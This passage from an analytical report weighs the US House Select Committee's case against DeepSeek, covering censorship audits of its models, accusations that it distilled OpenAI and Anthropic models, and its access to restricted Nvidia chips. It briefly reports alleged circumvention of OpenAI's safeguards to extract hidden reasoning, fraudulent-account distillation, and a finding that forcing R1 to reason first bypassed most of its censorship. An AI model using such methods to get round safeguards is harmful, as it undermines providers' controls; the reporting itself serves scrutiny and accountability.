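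Part of the gap comes from the audit's definition of censorship, under which a stock statement about Taiwan would not count as censored if it mentioned Taiwan. But R1 also produced reasoning on every topic that got a reply, whereas Promptfoo and Naseh and colleagues had found the reasoning missing. The distilled models censored almost nothing, so testing them can't be why Naseh's team found more censorship, although Qiu and colleagues suggested it was. Milder prompts are a likelier explanation. Many of the 646 topics concern public health, business or culture, and a request to comment on a social issue is less pointed than a direct question about Tiananmen Square.

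The American government's test measured how often a model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's claims. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, says that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American ones. The questions were politically sensitive, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*.

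Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading party claims in only 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2–3% for the American models. A model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen presumably repeats no false claims about it, so a heavily censored model could still score low. CAISI later used a larger set of questions and found that an updated R1, R1-0528, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, though the two sets of scores are not comparable. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* calls R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested by December 2025. V3.1's higher rate in Chinese fits a company complying with rules at home better than one trying to persuade Americans.

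### The app, the API and the weights

Where a model runs can also change its answers. The Select Committee, citing *Wired*, correctly distinguishes an automatic filter that removes responses from biases built into the model. The filter is part of DeepSeek's service. The API can also block requests, and it returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" for four of the 646 topics in the Chinese-language audit. Someone who downloads the weights gets neither control, only what DeepSeek put into the model during training.

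Researchers disagree about how much that is. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) asked eight chatbots 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics and measured how far each one's answers differed from the others'. They compared the meaning of the answers numerically and had AI models grade them for evasiveness and slant. R1 on DeepSeek's own service stood out clearly, but R1 on Amazon's cloud did not. Neither version stood out on 100 questions about American politics. To check the method, they trained a small Llama model on mixtures of DeepSeek's and Claude's answers, and its score rose with the share of DeepSeek answers. Most of the comparison chatbots were Western, so the scores measure how much a model's answers differ from those of Western models, not how accurate they are.

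This evidence alone would suggest that DeepSeek's censorship comes mainly from its service. But Naseh and colleagues report that it persists when people run R1 privately, and Ticong reports that CAISI found party narratives in models it ran from downloaded weights. The host's settings may explain the conflict. Naseh's team found that R1 answered nearly 98% of the prompts it had censored when they made it begin with some reasoning, so a host that made R1 reason every time would unintentionally remove most of the censorship. Nobody has shown that Amazon does this.

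Because the model's weights are open, others can also train the censorship out. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics and released the result as R1-1776. R1-1776 showed none of R1's censorship patterns on any of the 10,030 prompts. The Committee's conclusion that DeepSeek's chatbot "cannot be trusted to provide an unbiased or unfiltered perspective" is therefore reasonable for the app, but whether it applies to a copy of the model depends on who runs the copy and what they have changed.

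### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek's newer models still avoid criticism of China. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write social media posts promoting various claims. Fifty of the claims were harmless political facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. Another fifty were facts critical of China, such as that its military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. The researchers put each claim to the models in four differently worded English prompts, sent through OpenRouter.

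| Model (developer) | Harmless claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 96% | 18% |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai, China) | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 70% | 83% |

The percentages show how often each model wrote a post that kept the claim at full strength. They are not comparable with the 85%, because writing a post to promote a claim is a different task from answering a question, and OpenAI's model also wrote such posts less often when the claim was critical of China. The design's advantage over Promptfoo's is that the harmless claims serve as a control. The comparison shows that DeepSeek's models generally write political posts as asked, but do so less often when the subject is China. Quelle and colleagues could not tell how much of this came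 from training and how much from a filter. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, released in May 2026, doesn't help answer this for the new generation because it covers only capability and cost.

Unlike the other Chinese models, GLM 5.2 promoted nearly all the critical claims when asked in English, even though its developer works under the same Chinese law as DeepSeek. This weakens the Committee's claim that Chinese law alone explains how DeepSeek answers Americans.

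## Testimony, estimates and prosecutions: copied models and restricted chips

Outsiders can't easily check the Select Committee's findings that DeepSeek copied American models and runs on restricted chips, the way they can look up its shareholders or question its chatbot. The evidence of copying is mostly what a competitor told the Committee. For the chips, the Committee relies on a newsletter's estimate and a criminal case in Singapore that it describes inaccurately.

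### OpenAI's letter

In its letter, OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek employees got around safeguards in OpenAI's models to extract their reasoning, which the company normally hides from customers. It says R1's reasoning resembles that of OpenAI's models in structure and phrasing. It also alleges that DeepSeek employees used OpenAI's models to grade answers and to filter and rewrite training data.

The claims about employees concern what particular accounts did, so OpenAI should have the logs to prove them, and OpenAI may well be right. But the letter is on file and unpublished, so outsiders can't see what evidence OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in explaining how a much smaller competitor had nearly caught up. The resemblance is weaker evidence, because the web is full of text written by ChatGPT and any model trained on web pages will pick up some of its patterns.

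The Committee repeats OpenAI's remark that DeepSeek, not an American lab, was the first to deploy a model replicating OpenAI's reasoning models. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article, points out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1. The article, which the Committee cites for its chip figures, also suggests that DeepSeek could have moved so fast without copying, because training models to reason was new and modest amounts of computing still brought large gains. Patel and colleagues nonetheless thought some of DeepSeek's data had come from OpenAI's models.

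Even if everything in the letter is true, it most clearly shows a breach of contract. The Committee quotes OpenAI's terms of use, but it cites no statute or court ruling to support calling the conduct "unlawful" or "stealing". The same terms let customers own the outputs they receive, so "stealing" is an awkward word for keeping them. Using deception or bypassing technical barriers could break other laws, such as those on computer fraud, but that depends on details the Committee hasn't published.

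### How DeepSeek says it trained R1

In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, Guo and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It describes a method in which the model attempts math and coding problems and receives a reward when its final answer is correct. Over many attempts the model develops longer reasoning without human examples to imitate. DeepSeek then added some examples and further training to make R1's answers more readable.

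DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. This denial is narrower than the accusation, which also covers grading answers and filtering data. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3, the model underneath R1, had trained on web pages containing many answers from OpenAI's models and might have absorbed some of their knowledge indirectly. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's reasoning, but thought other labs' replications showed that the method probably didn't need it.

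DeepSeek may have both copied and invented. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued in March 2025 that its technical advances were real. Patel and colleagues agreed, and singled out multi-head latent attention, a technique that cuts the memory a model needs to keep track of a conversation by about 93%. DeepSeek released it in May 2024, four months before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. A competitor can't obtain an internal design like that by collecting a chatbot's answers. The Committee's description of R1 as an "imitation AI model" doesn't account for this work.

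### Further accusations in 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told the Committee in a memo that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees were still trying to get around its access restrictions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published eleven days later, accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 150,000 of these exchanges, less than 1%, to DeepSeek. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek, but its report of similar conduct, based on its own records, makes OpenAI's account more believable. Neither statement establishes how DeepSeek trained R1.

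In September, three US security agencies also accused DeepSeek and five other companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). It is standard, but that doesn't address the complaint about fraudulent accounts. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with US models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

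### The estimate of 60,000 chips

The Committee's count of DeepSeek's chips comes from SemiAnalysis. The table also shows when the US government began requiring a licence to sell each chip to China.

| Nvidia chip | Estimated number | Licence required since | Could DeepSeek or High-Flyer have bought it legally without a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | August 2022 | Yes, High-Flyer invested in them in 2021 |
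| H800 | 10,000 | October 2023 | Yes, before that date |
| H100 | 10,000 | August 2022 | No, if the chips were for use in China |
| H20 | 30,000 | April 2025 | Yes, until a week before the report |

The Committee says DeepSeek reportedly uses tens of thousands of chips "that are currently restricted". This is literally true, but it doesn't mean DeepSeek bought them illegally. Half of the estimated total are H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the rules and could still sell to China when SemiAnalysis published its estimate. The Committee itself recommends that the government extend the controls to the H20, and elsewhere complains that American companies supply "the most advanced chips permissible". Patel and colleagues wrote that "the lag in export controls is the key" to how DeepSeek got such a large cluster, but the Committee omits this explanation.

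The 10,000 H100s are the clearest problem. Washington restricted the H100 before Nvidia began selling it in volume, so earlier legal sales to China can't explain them. DeepSeek could have lawfully rented H100s in another country, because the export controls did not generally cover remote access, a gap the Committee recommends closing. But Patel and colleagues say DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers, which makes renting a less likely explanation for so many chips.

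The Committee also makes the estimate sound firmer than it was. Patel and colleagues wrote "we believe" and "around", and described chips to which DeepSeek had "access". They said High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips, which were spread over several places and also used for trading. The Committee wrote that "DeepSeek has at least 60,000 Nvidia chips", though its sentence introducing the list uses "likely" and "access". The chief executive of Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data, had made a much stronger claim, that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, according to Wccftech's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*. Patel and colleagues corrected this, explaining that their figure of 50,000 combined the H100, H800 and H20.

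DeepSeek's papers mention only chips that it could have bought legally. It says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. The *Nature* paper and its supplement say that R1's further training used 512 H800s and cost $294,000, and that DeepSeek used A100s for earlier experiments. These disclosures are plausible, but they mainly cover two training runs, not all the chips DeepSeek has, and a company holding smuggled H100s would have good reason to leave them out.

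### Nvidia's sales through Singapore

To support its smuggling claim, the Committee charts Nvidia's revenue from China and Singapore. In January 2022, China's share was about 25% and Singapore's was under 5%. After the export controls, the two trends reversed. The Committee says Nvidia's filings list Singapore as "the destination" for a significant part of its sales, although shipments there account for less than 2% of its revenue. It asks whether Chinese customers were diverting the rest.

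Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025 says that customers use Singapore "to centralize invoicing" and that the products almost always go elsewhere. A Singapore minister gave parliament a similar account in February 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), and put physical deliveries to Singapore at less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. A company that buys chips for a data center in Taiwan and pays through a Singapore office would produce the same gap as a smuggler. The chart is therefore a reason to ask Nvidia for its customers' names, as the Committee did, but not evidence of where the chips went. The figures also do not verify Nvidia's assurance that the chips did not go to China.

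### The Singapore prosecutions

The Committee's most serious error is its claim that Singapore charged three people "in connection with the illegal export of advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek". Its footnote cites a Reuters story whose headline says only that media linked the fraud charges to Nvidia chips. Fortune (2025) quotes the police, who accused one man of deceiving a server supplier and the other two of conspiring to commit fraud, which are offences under Singapore law rather than violations of US export controls.

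Prosecutors said the men had lied to the American manufacturers Dell and Super Micro about where servers would end up, in transactions worth $390 million. The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025) attributed the connection to DeepSeek to Singapore media. The Star's *Singapore adds charges against men suspected of server fraud* (2025) reported that the servers had gone on to Malaysia and that, in March 2025, the authorities were still trying to establish their final destination. The Committee published its account of the case six weeks later. In June, Yong of Reuters was still attributing the DeepSeek link to local media.

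The Committee also notes that the arrests came "immediately after" its leaders warned in a January letter about smuggling through Singapore. Singapore's home affairs minister said the inquiry began with an anonymous tip that did not come from any country.

Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reported in July that prosecutors had since charged four companies and a fourth person, the chief financial officer of the Aperia Group, which includes three of the companies. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 the group's executives told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Police seized about S$1 million and barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026) reports that the four had not entered pleas at the start of July.

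In November prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, on 41 counts. AsiaOne reported that two companies connected to Shi allegedly acquired 917 servers from an Aperia company. Six companies now face charges. The reported charges do not identify DeepSeek as a customer, and both Chua and AsiaOne mention it only as background. The servers may have reached DeepSeek, but the Committee presented this as part of the charges when no prosecutor had alleged it.

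### Claims of shell companies and smuggled Blackwell chips

The State Department official who accused DeepSeek in June 2025 of aiding China's military also told Reuters that it had large numbers of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". Three other people told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s obtained after the ban, though far fewer than 50,000. Reuters could not verify the number. These accusations support the Committee's suspicion better than anything in its report, but they depend on unnamed people.

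In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. According to its sources, buyers installed the chips in data centers outside China, waited until inspectors had approved them, then took the servers apart and shipped them to China in pieces. Nvidia called such smuggling "farfetched" and said it had seen nothing to substantiate it but pursued every tip. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official didn't say how the government got this information. China's embassy in Washington objected to the politicization of trade and technology.

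If these accounts are correct, DeepSeek has gone well beyond what the Committee alleged in 2025. But the accounts concern later models and don't show how DeepSeek obtained the chips for R1.

### The Committee's inquiry into Nvidia

Documents that the Committee obtained from Nvidia led to a different criticism. In a Select Committee letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (2026), Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia's engineers had given DeepSeek "extensive technical support" that helped it get near-frontier performance out of H800 chips. Nvidia had also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a ready-to-run product for business customers.

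The letter quotes Nvidia records in which the company credits an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and boasts that V3 needed only 2.788 million H800 hours. Both phrases also appear in DeepSeek's public December 2024 paper on V3, where DeepSeek credits the co-design to itself, so they are weak evidence that Nvidia's help produced the savings. The unpublished records may contain more, and it would be normal for a chip supplier to help a large customer use its products.

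Moolenaar concedes in the letter that DeepSeek appeared at the time to be a civilian research lab, was on no US blacklist, and received "standard technical support". He does not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law, but argues that it couldn't tell which Chinese customers would end up serving the military, so a licence that depends on such a judgement offers little protection. Yet his summary of *DeepSeek Unmasked* drops the report's remaining hedges and says that DeepSeek "steals intellectual property" and "runs on" restricted chips. Nvidia replied that it would make no sense for China's military to depend on American technology, but did not address the question of technical help.

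The inquiry widened in November 2026 because of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that US investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who US officials allege had ties to Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and Beijing calls the espionage allegations baseless, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

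Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". House members questioned him under oath about that statement on 1 December 2026 and got no direct answer, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Two days later he conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that Huang learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed, but Nvidia did not put Megaspeed on its no-sell list until June 2025.

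*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang still maintains Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China. Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell on to data centers and cloud companies, so this could be true even if Nvidia missed extensive smuggling. Huang's admission supports the Committee's general warning of 2025. But he was answering questions about smuggling in general and about Megaspeed, and his admission doesn't establish that any of the chips went to DeepSeek.

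### What became of the chip recommendations

The government restricted the H20 just before the Committee's request became public. The Commerce Department told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that the company would need a licence, and Nvidia disclosed this on 15 April, a day before the report came out. The restriction lasted about three months. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences, and in August the Trump administration agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue from the licensed sales.

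In December 2025 President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which matches the H100's computing power and has more memory. Approved Chinese customers could then buy a better chip than the H100, the chip in SemiAnalysis's estimate that was hardest to explain by legal means. The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that the chips will not serve military users, and forbids buyers from giving such users remote access. In his letter, Moolenaar welcomed these conditions but asked the department to enforce them strictly, even if that stopped all H200 exports to China.

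The Committee also wanted companies to build location checks into chips before they could get licences for countries with a high risk of diversion. Nvidia has since deployed Fleet Intelligence, which helps locate its chips, Mollman reported, but this is the seller's own offering and not the licensing condition the Committee asked for. On 4 December 2026, Moolenaar and Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, were still urging Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year, in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). By their account, Huang had agreed under oath that advanced chip sales need strong licensing rules.
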